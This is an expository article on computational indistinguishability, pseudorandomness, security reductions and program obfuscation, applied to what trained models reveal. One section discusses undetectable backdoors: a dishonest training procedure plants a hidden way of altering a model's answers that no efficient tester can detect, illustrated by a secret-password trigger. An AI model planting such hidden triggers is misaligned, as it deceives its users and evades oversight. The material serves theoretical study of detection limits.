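# Computational indistinguishability and pseudorandomness as tools for reasoning about what learned models can and cannot reveal

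## What does it mean that no efficient test can tell two things apart?

Two probability distributions are computationally indistinguishable when no efficient procedure, given a sample from one of them, can tell which one it came from noticeably better than by guessing. The idea dates from the early 1980s, when Manuel Blum, Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Andrew Yao used it to define secrecy and randomness mathematically, and modern encryption still relies on it. Researchers have since used the same definition in machine learning to study what an outsider can find out about a trained model from its weights, its answers or its text. MIT's *Cryptography and Machine Learning* (2026), a course by Goldwasser and Vinod Vaikuntanathan, treats it as a basic tool for studying watermarks, privacy and hidden faults in models.

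The definition makes randomness depend on the observer. Goldreich (2001), in *Lecture Notes on Pseudorandomness*, contrasts it with two older theories. Claude Shannon's information theory measures how much randomness a distribution contains, and Kolmogorov complexity measures a single string by the length of the shortest program that prints it. Under either theory, a short random string can never yield a longer one that counts as perfectly random. The computational theory allows this because "random" there means only that no efficient observer can tell the difference. Goldreich gives the example of a coin spinning in the air. Its motion already settles the outcome, so someone with good instruments and a fast enough computer might predict it. For a person calling heads or tails, though, the odds are even.

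### Advantage, and a slightly unfair coin

A distinguisher is a procedure that receives one of two objects and outputs 0 or 1 to guess which one it received. Its advantage is the difference between the probability that it outputs 1 on the first object and the probability that it outputs 1 on the second. A procedure that always outputs 1 has advantage zero, and so does one that ignores its input and flips a coin. If a distinguisher with advantage *a* is equally likely to receive either object, it can guess correctly with probability ½ + *a*/2.

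With no limit on computing time, the largest possible advantage between two distributions X and Y is their total variation distance:

TV(X, Y) = ½ Σ |Pr[X = z] − Pr[Y = z]|, summed over all outcomes z.

Wichs and Kiffer state in *Computationally secure cryptography* (2017) that the sum and the best advantage are equal. The best distinguisher outputs 1 exactly when an outcome is more likely under X than under Y. The University of Tartu's *Computational Indistinguishability* (2010) uses the Neyman–Pearson theorem, a standard result on statistical tests, to show that comparing likelihoods this way is optimal.

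On one flip, the distance between a fair coin and a coin that lands heads with probability 0.51 is ½(0.01 + 0.01) = 0.01, so the best possible tester, which guesses "biased" on heads, is correct 50.5% of the time. Over 10,000 flips, the fair coin gives 5,000 heads on average and the biased one 5,100, each with a standard deviation of about 50. A tester that guesses "biased" at 5,050 heads or more does so with probability about 0.16 for the fair coin and about 0.84 for the biased one, an advantage of about 0.68. Comparing likelihoods puts the threshold at almost exactly this point, so no other test on the 10,000 flips would do better. At 40,000 flips the advantage is about 0.95.

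So the claim "advantage at most 0.01" is true of these coins for a tester with one flip, but badly false for a tester with ten thousand. Any claim with a fixed number in it has to state how many samples the tester gets. For a small bias δ, about 1/δ² flips bring the advantage to 0.68. Halving the bias means the tester needs four times as many flips, which is little protection against someone who can collect data easily. A bias of 2⁻¹²⁸ would take about 2²⁵⁶ flips to expose, which is more than anyone could ever collect.

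### The formal definition

Cryptographers want the second situation without having to fix a particular computer or number of seconds. They therefore give every scheme a security parameter *n*, often the key length in bits, and study what happens as *n* grows. They compare distribution ensembles, which are sequences X₁, X₂, X₃, … with one distribution for each value of *n*. A procedure is "efficient" if it runs in probabilistic polynomial time, meaning that it may flip coins and its running time stays below some fixed power of *n*.

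A function of *n* is negligible if, for every constant *c*, it eventually stays below 1/*n*ᶜ. The function 2⁻ⁿ is negligible. Wichs and Kiffer list ½, 1/log *n* and 1/*n*² as functions that are not, along with a function that equals 2⁻ⁿ for even *n* and ½ for odd *n*, since a scheme with that failure rate would be worthless at every odd key length. This threshold suits the definition of "efficient" as polynomial-time because a polynomial times a negligible function is still negligible. An efficient attacker therefore cannot raise a negligible chance of success to a non-negligible one by repeating the attack. If the chance were 1/*n*², about *n*² attempts would be enough.

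With these terms in place, two ensembles X and Y are computationally indistinguishable if for every probabilistic polynomial-time distinguisher D there is a negligible function ε such that, for every *n*,

|Pr[D(Xₙ) = 1] − Pr[D(Yₙ) = 1]| ≤ ε(*n*).

The probability is over both the draw of the object and D's coin flips. Many authors strengthen the definition by letting D be non-uniform, which means it may use a different algorithm, or different stored advice, for each *n*.

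The definition describes behaviour as *n* grows, so it doesn't directly apply to a single system of fixed size. DES, an old encryption standard, has 56-bit keys and no larger version. A tester who asks for the encryption of one block and then tries all 2⁵⁶ keys can tell DES from a random scrambling of blocks with advantage at least 0.996. Whether that counts as a break depends on how hard it is to run 2⁵⁶ trials, which an asymptotic definition doesn't address. A concrete version of the definition handles such cases by requiring that no tester running for at most *t* steps has advantage above ε. Wichs and Kiffer find this version cumbersome because the right *t* and ε are unclear and the step count depends on the model of computation, though they add that almost all results carry over. A trained network also has a fixed size, so an asymptotic theorem about a family of networks gives a reason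 to expect security at a large enough size but doesn't give a numerical bound for a particular network.

### Identical, statistically close, computationally close

Two distributions can be hard to tell apart in three senses, each weaker than the last. In the strictest sense, they are identical. Suppose a sender hides one bit by flipping a fair coin and reversing the bit if the coin lands heads. The transmitted bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever the original bit was, so every distinguisher has advantage exactly zero, however long it runs.

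Statistically indistinguishable distributions may differ, but their total variation distance is negligible. For example, the distance between a uniformly random *n*-bit string and a uniformly random *n*-bit string other than all zeros is 2⁻ⁿ. Unlimited computation does not make them easier to tell apart, because the only conclusive evidence is the all-zeros string, which rarely appears.

Two computationally indistinguishable things may differ completely, even though no efficient test can detect the difference. Goldwasser and Micali (1982), in *Probabilistic Encryption & How To Play Mental Poker*, built their encryption on the problem of deciding whether a number is a perfect square in arithmetic modulo N, where N is the product of two odd primes. A quick calculation called the Jacobi symbol rules out half of the candidates as non-squares, and exactly half of those that remain are squares.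 For N = 15, the remaining numbers are 1, 2, 4 and 8, of which 1 and 4 are squares. Since no remaining number is both a square and a non-square, the total variation distance between a random square and a random non-square from this group is 1, the maximum. Anyone who knows the two primes can quickly tell them apart. For large N, nobody has found an efficient way to do so without the primes, and Goldwasser and Micali assume that none exists.

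Goldreich proves by counting, without any assumption, that such a gap exists. Let Xₙ be a uniform choice from a list of 2^(n/2) randomly picked strings of length *n*. Any one fixed circuit will almost certainly accept strings from the list at nearly the same rate as strings in general. The chance that a random list fails this condition for a given circuit is so small that the sum over all circuits of up to 2^(n/8) gates is still below 1, so some list must fool all of them. At *n* = 800, the list holds 2⁴⁰⁰ of the 2⁸⁰⁰ possible strings, and no circuit with 2¹⁰⁰ gates gets an advantage of even 2⁻¹⁰⁰. A tester with unlimited computation could look the string up in the list and would almost never err.

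However, no efficient procedure can draw from this Xₙ. Goldreich notes that efficient procedures can generate two distributions that are far apart yet computationally indistinguishable only if pseudorandom generators exist. These are efficient functions that stretch a short random seed into a longer random-looking string. Nobody has proved that they exist, and a proof would also settle the P versus NP question. Trained models come from efficient procedures, so claims that they hide something present in principle nearly always depend on the assumption that a particular problem is hard.

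### What the tester gets to see

The definition above gives the distinguisher one sample. This simplification is mostly harmless when the advantage is negligible. Goldreich proves that if efficient procedures can generate both distributions, then indistinguishability on one sample implies indistinguishability on any polynomial number of samples. The proof is a hybrid argument, which replaces the samples from one distribution with samples from the other, one at a time, so *m* samples raise the best efficient advantage at most about *m*-fold. If the advantage on one sample is at most 2⁻¹²⁸, the advantage on a trillion samples is at most about 3 × 10⁻²⁷. The bound is useless for the coins, because 10,000 samples with an advantage of 0.01 each give a limit of 100, and no advantage exceeds 1.

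The condition that the samples can be generated efficiently matters. Goldreich and Sudan (1998), in *Computational Indistinguishability*, construct pairs of distributions that an efficient tester can separate with *k* + 1 samples but not with *k*. At least one distribution in any such pair cannot be generated efficiently, and the effect disappears if the tester is non-uniform. Marcussen, Putterman and Vadhan connect the computational question to the coin calculation by replacing the two distributions with a pair of stand-ins whose ordinary statistical distance determines how many samples an efficient tester of the originals needs.

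Where the object is a trained model, the tester may have any of three kinds of access, and each gives more than the one before:

- Samples: the tester sees outputs that it did not choose, such as text that other people generated with a language model and published.
- Queries, or black-box access: the tester picks inputs and sees the outputs, as a customer of a paid online service does. It can choose each question in the light of earlier answers.
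- The full description, or white-box access: the tester holds the weights and the code, as anyone does who downloads an openly released model.

Wichs and Kiffer prove that if X and Y are computationally indistinguishable, they remain so after the same efficient program processes both. An efficient program can run a model on chosen inputs, so if no efficient test can distinguish two kinds of model given their weights, none can distinguish them using queries alone.

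Two programs that no efficient tester can tell apart by queries may still be easy to tell apart by reading their code, so whether a change is undetectable depends on the tester's access. Suppose a program behaves normally except on one secret 128-bit password, where it does something else. A tester who submits a billion guesses has a probability of about 3 × 10⁻³⁰ of hitting the password, so by queries alone the program looks just like an unmodified one. A tester with the source code can read the line that checks the password. Program obfuscation aims to prevent this by rewriting code so that it runs as before but is hard to understand.

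### How "reveals nothing" becomes a definition

Goldwasser and Micali were thinking of poker played over the telephone with encrypted cards, where a cheat could spoil the game by learning only a card's suit or colour. The encryption schemes of the time guaranteed only that recovering the entire message was hard. Goldwasser and Micali compared this to covering one's face with a handkerchief, since close friends can still recognise the person and strangers can still see their height and hair colour. They also observed that if encryption is a fixed function of the message, it always leaks something. For instance, anyone can check whether the ciphertext, read as a number, is even, and the message alone determines the answer. They therefore flipped coins during encryption, so that each message has many possible encryptions.

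Saying precisely that nothing leaks is harder than it looks. Lindell (2017), in *How To Simulate It*, gives the reason: the attacker may know things already, for example that the message is in English, and one cannot blame the encryption for that. The definition has to count only what the ciphertext adds. Semantic security, which Goldwasser and Micali introduced, does so by comparing two parties. In Lindell's modern version, for every efficient attacker A who sees the ciphertext there must be an efficient A′ who does not see it, such that for every message distribution and every function *f* of the message M,

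Pr[A(ciphertext, length of M, side information) = *f*(M)] ≤ Pr[A′(length of M, side information) = *f*(M)] + negligible.

If A′ does as well without the ciphertext, then seeing the ciphertext did not help A. Both are given the length of the message, so the definition does not require encryption to hide it. A claim that something "reveals nothing" always means that it reveals nothing beyond what is already assumed to be known.

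A second definition, which sounds much weaker, requires only that the encryptions of any two messages be computationally indistinguishable. *The Notion of Security for Probabilistic Cryptosystems* (Micali, Rackoff and Sloan, 1987) proved the two definitions equivalent. *GM-Security and Semantic Security Revisited* (Dodis and Ruhl, 1999) gave a much shorter proof for a slightly modified version of semantic security, in which an attacker must be able to check whether a guess at *f* is right. Semantic security implies indistinguishability by a short argument. If someone can tell encryptions of two messages apart, they can predict *f* better than chance when those two are the only possible messages, each has probability ½, and *f* is the label saying which one was encrypted.

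The same cards show the other direction. Suppose an attacker who sees an encrypted card names its suit correctly 35% of the time, compared with 25% for blind guessing. We can use this attacker to tell two encryptions apart. We draw two cards at random, encrypt the first, and run the attacker on the result. If the suit it names matches exactly one of the two cards, we guess that card; otherwise we flip a coin. The named suit matches the encrypted card with probability 0.35 and the other card with probability 0.25, because the other card played no part in the encryption. Our guess is therefore right with probability ½ + ½(0.35 − 0.25) = 0.55, an advantage of 0.10. Any leak about a checkable property can be used in this way, so showing that encryptions can't be told apart is enough to rule out every such leak.

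The equivalence also shows how to build A′. It runs A as a subroutine and gives it an encryption of a string of zeros instead of an encryption of the real message. If A behaved differently on the zeros, its behaviour would distinguish the two encryptions. A′ is an early case of what cryptographers now call a simulator, a procedure that produces, without the secret, something the attacker cannot tell from the real thing. Cryptographers later used simulation to define security far beyond encryption. In a zero-knowledge proof, for example, one party convinces another that a statement is true and reveals nothing else, which means that a simulator could have produced the other party's whole view of the conversation by itself.

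In this general form, the definition also applies to learned models. An object reveals nothing about a secret if no efficient test can distinguish it from an object made without the secret. The object may be a ciphertext, a set of weights or a paragraph of text.

### Why every claim needs a reference distribution

Computational indistinguishability is a relation between distributions. In Kolmogorov's theory a single string can be random, but the computational theory has no such notion, because a trivial distinguisher can tell any two different fixed strings apart with advantage 1 by checking its input against a copy of one of them written into its code. The same is true of two fixed files of model weights that differ in one digit. The claim that a particular model is "indistinguishable" is therefore incomplete unless one specifies the random process that produced it, a second process that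 produces the models for comparison, and the access and number of samples that the tester has.

The second process supplies the reference distribution. In a typical case from MIT's lectures, an honest training procedure and a dishonest one each take the same data and return a model. The dishonest procedure plants a hidden way of changing its model's answers, and the claim is that no efficient tester can tell which procedure ran. Both procedures make random choices, such as the starting values of the weights, and the resulting variation among honest models makes it possible for a dishonest one to go undetected.

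The answer therefore depends largely on the choice of reference. A tampered model may be indistinguishable from honest models that started from random weights, but distinguishable from honest models that all started from the same published weights. If honest training involves no randomness, the reference is a single file, and anyone with the data and computing power to repeat the training can detect even the smallest alteration by comparing the two files digit by digit.

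## How is such a claim proved, and what can make the proof worthless?

There are infinitely many efficient tests, so a proof of computational indistinguishability can't check each one. Cryptographers instead prove that if any efficient test could tell the two objects apart, it could be used to efficiently solve a problem for which people have spent years looking for an efficient solution without finding one. The simplest object with such a proof is the pseudorandom generator, and most later constructions start from one.

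### Stretching a seed

A pseudorandom generator (PRG) is an efficient deterministic function G that turns a random seed of *n* bits into a longer string of *m* bits that is computationally indistinguishable from *m* uniformly random bits. G may be public, but the seed stays secret.

Counting shows that G's output is statistically far from random. Suppose G doubles the length of its *n*-bit seed. There are 2ⁿ seeds, so at most 2ⁿ of the 2²ⁿ strings of length 2*n* are possible outputs. A tester that outputs 1 exactly when its input is a possible output of G always outputs 1 on a string from G, but does so with probability at most 2ⁿ/2²ⁿ = 2⁻ⁿ on a uniformly random string. Its advantage, and so the total variation distance between the two distributions, is at least 1 − 2⁻ⁿ. The University of Ottawa's *CSI 5138* (2023), a course on computational complexity, gives the general bound 1 − 2ⁿ⁻ᵐ for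 *m*-bit outputs, so even one extra bit puts the output at distance ½ or more from uniform.

This difference is hard to detect only because computation is limited. The obvious way to run the test is to try every seed, which would take about 10¹⁹ years for 128-bit seeds at a trillion trials per second. A generator is good if nobody can do much better than trying every seed.

### Predicting the next bit

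Ordinary statistical tests are a poor guide to whether a generator is good. Many simulation programs have used the rule *x* → *ax* + *b* modulo M, which passes the usual checks for balance and correlation. Suppose M = 101 and an observer sees the outputs 5, 67 and 3. The successive differences are 62 and −64, and −64 equals 37 modulo 101. Each difference is *a* times the one before, so *a* = 12 and *b* = 7. The observer can now predict every later output, starting with 43.

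This failure suggests another definition. A generator is next-bit unpredictable if, for every position *i*, no efficient procedure that sees the first *i* − 1 bits of the output can guess bit *i* with probability noticeably above ½. Andrew Yao proved in 1982 that this is equivalent to passing every efficient test, even though prediction is only one kind of test.

One direction is easy to prove. Given a predictor that guesses the next bit correctly with probability ½ + δ, a tester can run it on the start of a string and output 1 if the guess matches the actual next bit. The guess is right exactly half the time on random bits, so the tester has advantage δ.

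*COS522* (Arora, 2011) outlines the proof of the other direction, which turns any tester D into a predictor. Let Hᵢ be an *m*-bit string whose first *i* bits come from the generator and whose remaining bits are random, so H₀ is entirely random and Hₘ is the generator's output. Suppose D outputs 1 with probability *p*ᵢ on Hᵢ and distinguishes H₀ from Hₘ with advantage ε. The *m* differences *p*ᵢ − *p*ᵢ₋₁ then add up to ε (after swapping D's outputs if necessary), so at least one of them is ε/*m* or more. For that *i*, Hᵢ and Hᵢ₋₁ differ only in whether bit *i* comes from the generator or a coin flip, so D's output must depend on whether that bit matches the generator's.

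The predictor takes the first *i* − 1 bits, fills in bit *i* with a coin flip and the rest with random bits, and runs D. If D outputs 1, the predictor guesses that bit *i* is the coin flip's value, and otherwise it guesses the opposite. For example, if D outputs 1 with probability 0.60 when bit *i* is correct and 0.50 when it is wrong, the predictor is right with probability ½(0.60) + ½(0.50) = 0.55. In general, its success probability is ½ + (*p*ᵢ − *p*ᵢ₋₁).

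It follows that a generator whose next bit is unpredictable also has an unpredictable previous bit, because a random string read backwards is still random.

The proof guarantees a predictor whose advantage is smaller than the tester's by a factor equal to the length of the string, though, as Fefferman, Shaltiel, Umans and Viola (2010) describe in *On Beating the Hybrid Argument*. If a tester has advantage 0.1 on a million-bit output, the proof guarantees only a predictor that beats ½ by one in ten million. This loss makes no difference asymptotically, because the length is only polynomial.

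### From a generator to a function

A generator produces one string of limited length, but many applications need something that behaves like a random table with far too many entries to write down. Alan Turing described an early version of this idea. He had put a small program on a Manchester computer that took one sixteen-figure number and returned another, and he defied anyone to learn enough from its outputs to predict the result for an untried number.

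*How to Construct Random Functions* (Goldreich, Goldwasser and Micali, 1984) made this precise. A pseudorandom function (PRF) is a family of functions Fₛ, one for each secret key *s*, that anyone holding the key can compute efficiently. An efficient tester that can query the function has only a negligible advantage in telling Fₛ with a random key from a truly random function. Writing down a random function from *n* bits to *n* bits takes *n* · 2ⁿ bits (Garg, *Pseudorandom Functions*, 2026). For *n* = 128 that is 2¹³⁵ bits, which the pseudorandom function replaces with a 128-bit key.

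The construction needs only a generator G that doubles the length of its seed. Call the left half of the output G₀ and the right half G₁. The key sits at the top of a binary tree, and every node has two children, labelled with the G₀ and G₁ of its own label. To compute the function, start at the key and read the input one bit at a time, going to the left child on 0 and the right child on 1. The label at the end of the path is the output, so

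Fₛ(010) = G₀(G₁(G₀(*s*))).

A toy generator with two-bit seeds shows the steps. Let G(00) = 1001, G(01) = 1100, G(10) = 0111 and G(11) = 0010, and let the key be 10. For the input 011, the first bit selects the left half of G(10), which is 01. The second bit selects the right half of G(01), which is 00. The third selects the right half of G(00), so the output is 01. With 128-bit inputs the tree has 2¹²⁸ leaves, but it never has to be stored, because each evaluation follows a single path and calls the generator only 128 times.

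### The hybrid argument and its price

The proof that this function is pseudorandom uses the same device as Yao's theorem. A hybrid argument connects two objects by a chain of intermediate ones, called hybrids, in which each neighbouring pair differs in a single small change. If a tester outputs 1 with probability *p*₀ on the first object, *p*₁ on the next, and so on up to *p*_T, the triangle inequality gives

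|*p*₀ − *p*_T| ≤ |*p*₀ − *p*₁| + |*p*₁ − *p*₂| + … + |*p*_(T−1) − *p*_T|.

The total advantage is at most the sum of the advantages at the separate steps.

For the tree, the first hybrid is the real function. The second has independent random labels on the two nodes just below the key and uses the generator from there down. The third has random labels on the four nodes below those, and so on until the leaves have random labels and the function is truly random. Moving down one level may change a huge number of labels, but a tester that makes *q* queries follows at most *q* paths, so it can notice changes below at most *q* nodes per level. Garg's proof therefore splits each level into *q* smaller steps, each of which replaces the labels of one visited node's two children. Whoever runs the experiment draws random labels only when a query first needs them.

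Each small step replaces one output of G, computed from a random label, with a random string of the same length. A tester that detected the replacement could therefore distinguish G's output from random. The tester receives only leaves, so the label from which G computed the pair stays hidden from it, just as the seed is kept secret in the definition of a generator.

With *n*-bit inputs and *q* queries there are *nq* steps, so Lynn's *The Goldreich-Goldwasser-Micali Construction* bounds the tester's advantage by *nq*ε, where ε is the best advantage against the generator. For example, 128-bit inputs and 8,192 queries give 2²⁰ steps. If each step contributes at most 2⁻⁸⁰, the total is at most 2²⁰ · 2⁻⁸⁰ = 2⁻⁶⁰, or about one in 10¹⁸. With 2⁴⁰ queries to the same construction, the bound rises to 2⁻³³, about one in nine billion. At 2⁷³ queries it reaches 1, so this proof no longer rules out an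 attack, though it doesn't show that one exists.

Two conditions are easy to overlook. The chain can't be too long, since 2⁸⁰ steps with advantage 2⁻⁸⁰ each add up to 1. A single negligible bound must also cover every step. For example, say step *i* has advantage 1 when the security parameter equals *i* and 0 otherwise. For any fixed *i*, this advantage is negligible because it is zero for all larger security parameters. Yet when the security parameter is *n*, a chain of *n* steps has a total advantage of 1. Proofs usually avoid this problem by picking a step at random, which gives a single efficient attack whose advantage is the average over all steps.

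### Reductions

Both proofs used a successful tester to build a procedure that broke something else. Such a proof is called a reduction, and it works by proving the contrapositive. To prove "if the generator is secure, then the function is secure", we prove "if some efficient tester breaks the function, then some efficient procedure breaks the generator". The procedure runs the tester as a subroutine and doesn't depend on how it works, so the conclusion also covers testers that nobody has invented.

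Encryption gives a short, complete example. In *Pseudorandom Functions*, Bogdanov and Rosen analyse a scheme in which two people share the key *s* of a pseudorandom function Fₛ. To encrypt a message *m*, the sender picks a random string *r* of *k* bits and sends the pair (*r*, Fₛ(*r*) ⊕ *m*). Here ⊕ is XOR, which flips each bit of *m* where the corresponding bit of Fₛ(*r*) is 1. The receiver computes Fₛ(*r*) and flips the same bits back.

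To show that encryptions of *m*₀ and *m*₁ are indistinguishable, Bogdanov and Rosen go through three steps:

- Replace Fₛ with a truly random function R while still encrypting *m*₀. Suppose an attacker notices. Then a tester facing an unknown function could encrypt with that function, hand the results to the attacker and copy its output, and it would have the attacker's advantage in telling Fₛ from R. The step therefore costs at most ε, the best advantage against the pseudorandom function.
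- Switch from *m*₀ to *m*₁. The string R(*r*) is uniformly random, so R(*r*) ⊕ *m*₀ and R(*r*) ⊕ *m*₁ have exactly the same distribution unless the same *r* turns up in another encryption the attacker sees. An attacker of size *t* sees at most *t* encryptions, so this happens with probability at most *t*/2ᵏ. No hardness assumption is involved.
- Put Fₛ back in place of R, at a cost of at most ε again.

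The total is 2ε + *t*/2ᵏ. With *k* = 128 and *t* = 2⁶⁰, the second term is 2⁻⁶⁸, so the total depends almost entirely on the pseudorandom function.

A reduction has to show that any successful attack on a scheme could be used to solve the hard problem. Showing the reverse, that anyone who can factor large numbers could break the scheme, proves only that the scheme is no safer than factoring. There might still be an easier attack that doesn't involve factoring. When the reduction runs in the right direction, a successful attack is itself a discovery, because it yields an algorithm for a famous problem. MIT's lectures call this the win-win paradigm, since either the scheme is secure or we learn how to solve the problem.

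### The assumptions underneath

Every chain of reductions ends in a problem whose hardness nobody has proved. Three such assumptions support most of the results about learned models.

**One-way functions.** A function is one-way if it is easy to compute but, given its value at a random input, no efficient procedure can find any input with that value except with negligible probability. MIT's examples include raising a number *g* to a secret power modulo a large prime, and cubing a number modulo the product of two primes. This is the weakest of the three assumptions. Goldreich (2008) states in *Pseudorandom Generators* that generators secure against all efficient tests exist if and only if one-way functions exist, and the tree construction extends the equivalence to pseudorandom functions. Generators imply one-way functions because a length-doubling generator must itself be one-way. Anyone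 who could find seeds from its outputs could tell those outputs from random strings.

The evidence that one-way functions exist is that there are many unrelated candidates and only one has to work. Even a proof that P differs from NP wouldn't settle whether they exist, because NP-hardness concerns the worst inputs and a one-way function has to be hard on typical ones. *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (Goldberg, Nanashima and Oliveira, 2026) confirms that it is still open whether problems that are hard in the worst case stay hard on typical inputs, and whether hardness on typical inputs is enough for cryptography.

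Oded Regev introduced the **learning with errors (LWE)** problem in 2005. The solver must find a secret list of *n* numbers modulo *q* from many approximate linear equations in them. For example, with *q* = 97 and the secret (3, 5), the coefficients (10, 20) give 3 · 10 + 5 · 20 = 130, which is 33 modulo 97. After a small random error of 1, the solver sees the coefficients (10, 20) and the answer 34. If the equations were exact, eliminating one unknown at a time would recover the secret from about *n* of them. The errors prevent this because each elimination step multiplies and adds them until the result is useless. Most constructions assume that the pairs of coefficients and noisy answers are computationally indistinguishable from uniformly random pairs.

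LWE has unusually good support for an assumption about random instances. MIT's lectures describe it as at least as hard as approximating the length of the shortest vector in any *n*-dimensional integer lattice (a regular grid of points), so an efficient solver for random LWE instances would also work for the hardest lattices. The best known algorithms take exponential time, even on a quantum computer. But the lattice problem is itself only conjectured to be hard, and it allows such a loose approximation that nobody has shown it to be NP-hard.

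**Learning parity with noise (LPN).** Here the secret and the coefficients are bits, the arithmetic is modulo 2, and each answer is flipped with some fixed probability, say 1/8. This is the same as decoding a random linear error-correcting code, a problem coding theorists have worked on for decades. LPN is simpler to compute with than LWE, and some watermarks for generated text depend on it, but the evidence that it is hard is somewhat weaker. The best known algorithm for a constant error rate, due to Avrim Blum, Adam Kalai and Hal Wasserman, takes time 2^(O(*n*/log *n*)), slightly less than exponential. Researchers have connected LPN to a worst-case decoding problem only for error rates extremely close to ½.

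An application that needs only a pseudorandom function can in principle use one built from any one-way function. These generic constructions are slow, so in practice engineers use a standard cipher such as AES and assume directly that it is pseudorandom. Their evidence is that many attempts to break it have failed.

### When a valid proof does not apply

A correct reduction from a false assumption proves nothing about security. For example, anyone who can factor the modulus in Goldwasser and Micali's encryption can break it, and Peter Shor showed in 1994 that a large quantum computer could factor efficiently. Such a computer would make the encryption useless even though the reduction is correct. LWE and LPN have no known efficient quantum attack, which is a large part of their appeal. If P equaled NP, all three assumptions would fail, because an efficient procedure could find a key that fits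 the observed data.

A proof can also fail because the real tester has more access than the one in the definition. The tester of a pseudorandom function never sees the key. If it had the key, it could compute Fₛ at one input, compare the result with the output of the function it is testing, and be right almost every time. Bogdanov and Rosen add that, for suitable choices of the generator, someone with the key of the tree construction can efficiently find an input whose output is all zeros, which would be infeasible for a truly random function. So a proof based on pseudorandom functions may hold for a model that users can only query, but fail once its owner publishes the weights.

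Smaller changes in access also matter. Some proofs use a weak pseudorandom function, which only has to look random to a tester who sees its values at random inputs. If a secure one is changed to output its key on the all-zeros input, it remains secure in this sense, because a tester who sees only random 128-bit inputs will almost never encounter that input. But a tester who can choose inputs can learn the key with one query.

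The tree construction has a similar gap. The proof assumes that all inputs have the same length. Suppose an implementation also accepts shorter ones. In the toy example, asking for the two-bit input 01 returns the label 00. The tester can apply the public generator to that label to get G(00) = 1001, and so learns that F(010) = 10 and F(011) = 01 without asking for either.

Repeated use can also break a scheme, even when the tester has exactly the kind of access the definition describes. Suppose a sender hides a message by transmitting G(*s*) ⊕ *m*. For one message this is secure, because G(*s*) looks random. If the sender uses the same seed for a second message *m*′, an eavesdropper can XOR the two transmissions to cancel the masks and get *m* ⊕ *m*′, which shows every position where the messages agree. Goldreich's theorem that indistinguishability holds for many samples doesn't help, because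 it concerns independent samples, and these two share a seed.

Bogdanov and Rosen's encryption scheme avoids this by choosing a new *r* for each message, provided *r* is long enough. If *r* has only 32 bits, there is an even chance that two of the first 77,000 messages share an *r*, and those two leak in the same way.

### Putting numbers into the guarantee

Finally, a proof can be worthless because the parameters are too small for an asymptotic theorem to give a useful guarantee. The function 2^(−*n*/100) is negligible, so a scheme counts as secure if no tester's advantage exceeds it. But at *n* = 128 the bound is 0.41, which guarantees little, and it doesn't fall to 2⁻⁸⁰ until *n* = 8,000.

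An actual attack on LPN shows the same effect. A solver can pick *n* equations, assume that none contains an error, solve them by elimination and check the result against further equations. At an error rate of 1/8, the chance that all *n* are correct is (7/8)ⁿ. For *n* = 20 this is about 7%, so roughly fourteen attempts are enough. For *n* = 512, which is an instance of the same "hard" problem, it is about 2 × 10⁻³⁰.

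A construction can also weaken the guarantee by reducing the input size on which security depends. Yao's early method for extracting an unpredictable bit from a one-way function cut the input into many small pieces and applied the function to each. Goldreich and Levin objected that for inputs of practical size, the pieces are so short that an attacker can try every possibility. For example, if a 1,000-bit input is split into 50 pieces, each piece has 20 bits and about a million possible values. They replaced the method with one that avoids this loss of length.

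Concrete security addresses these problems by tracking explicit limits on the tester's steps (or logic gates), queries and advantage throughout the proof. An engineer starts from the protection the finished system needs and works backwards through the losses in each reduction to find a large enough key.

Bogdanov and Rosen's version of the tree theorem shows how much weaker the proved guarantee can be than the assumed one. Ignoring a constant factor, if no tester of size *t* has advantage above ε against the generator, then no tester of size *t*′ below √(*t*/*k*) has advantage above *kt*′ε against the function on *k*-bit inputs. Suppose no tester with 2¹²⁷ gates has advantage above 2⁻⁸⁰ against the generator. For 128-bit inputs, the theorem then covers only testers of up to about 2⁶⁰ gates, and its bound on the advantage of the largest is 2⁷ · 2⁶⁰ · 2⁻⁸⁰ = 2⁻¹³, or one in 8,192. In an asymptotic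 theorem, both the generator and the function would count as secure, and the difference between their guarantees would not appear.

Much of the loss comes from how steps and queries are counted. Bogdanov and Rosen trace the square root to the gates that the reduction uses to keep track of repeated queries, and they note that the loss is smaller in a more realistic model of a computer. The other large factor appears because the theorem lets the tester use all of its 2⁶⁰ steps for queries. If queries are counted separately, as in Lynn's bound, the advantage falls back to 2⁻⁶⁰ for a tester limited to 8,192 queries. This matters in practice because the operator of an online service can limit how many questions a customer asks but not how much computing the customer does with the answers.

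## When can two programs with the same behaviour hide how they work?

Obfuscation aims to remove the advantage of having a program's code over only being able to query it. An obfuscator is an efficient, usually randomised procedure that turns a program into another that gives the same output on every input and is at most polynomially longer. Cryptographers mostly define obfuscation for circuits, which are programs made of fixed arrangements of logic gates that take inputs of one length.

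Perfect obfuscation is easy when inputs are short. The owner of a program with 20 input bits can publish a table of all 1,048,576 outputs, which reveals only what someone could learn by querying the program on every input. A table for 64 input bits would need about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ entries, so the owner has to publish some kind of code instead.

### Code that reveals no more than queries

Virtual black-box obfuscation requires that the code be worth no more than query access. An obfuscator O meets this standard if for every efficient attacker A there is an efficient simulator S such that, for every circuit C,

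|Pr[A(O(C)) = 1] − Pr[S^C(size of C) = 1]| ≤ negligible.

The notation S^C means that S can query C but cannot see its code. Semantic security uses the same comparison, with a ciphertext instead of code.

In 2001 Boaz Barak and six colleagues proved that no obfuscator can do this for every program. Their proof uses a pair of programs built around two random secret strings α and β, say of 128 bits each:

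- C outputs β on the input α and a string of zeros on every other input.
- T takes the code of a program as its input, runs that code on α for a limited number of steps, and outputs 1 if the result is β and 0 otherwise.

An attacker who holds obfuscated versions of C and T can run the obfuscated T on the obfuscated code of C and get 1. Obfuscation can't prevent this, because the obfuscated C still maps α to β and the obfuscated T still checks for that. The same attack gives 0 when C is replaced with a program Z that outputs zeros on every input, so the attacker can tell the pair (C, T) from the pair (Z, T) with near certainty.

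To tell the pairs apart, a simulator with only query access would have to guess α or send T a program that happens to map α to β. With 2⁶⁰ queries, its chance of doing either is about 2⁻⁶⁸, so it outputs 1 with almost the same probability on both pairs. The attacker outputs 1 with probability 1 on one pair and nearly 0 on the other, so the simulator's probability must differ from the attacker's by almost ½ or more on at least one pair.

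Barak and colleagues merged the two into a single program that behaves as C if an extra input bit is 0 and as T if it is 1. The attacker fixes the bit at 0 to get code for C, then feeds that code to the merged program with the bit set to 1. This doesn't work directly for circuits, because a circuit can't accept an input longer than its own description. They therefore had the program output α in encrypted form and compute single gates on encrypted bits, so that the attacker can run the code of C on the encrypted α one gate at a time.

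These programs are contrived, and the theorem leaves open whether an obfuscator could protect many ordinary ones. However, under standard assumptions, the same method also gives pseudorandom functions that are secure against an attacker who can only query them, but that no obfuscator can protect in this sense.

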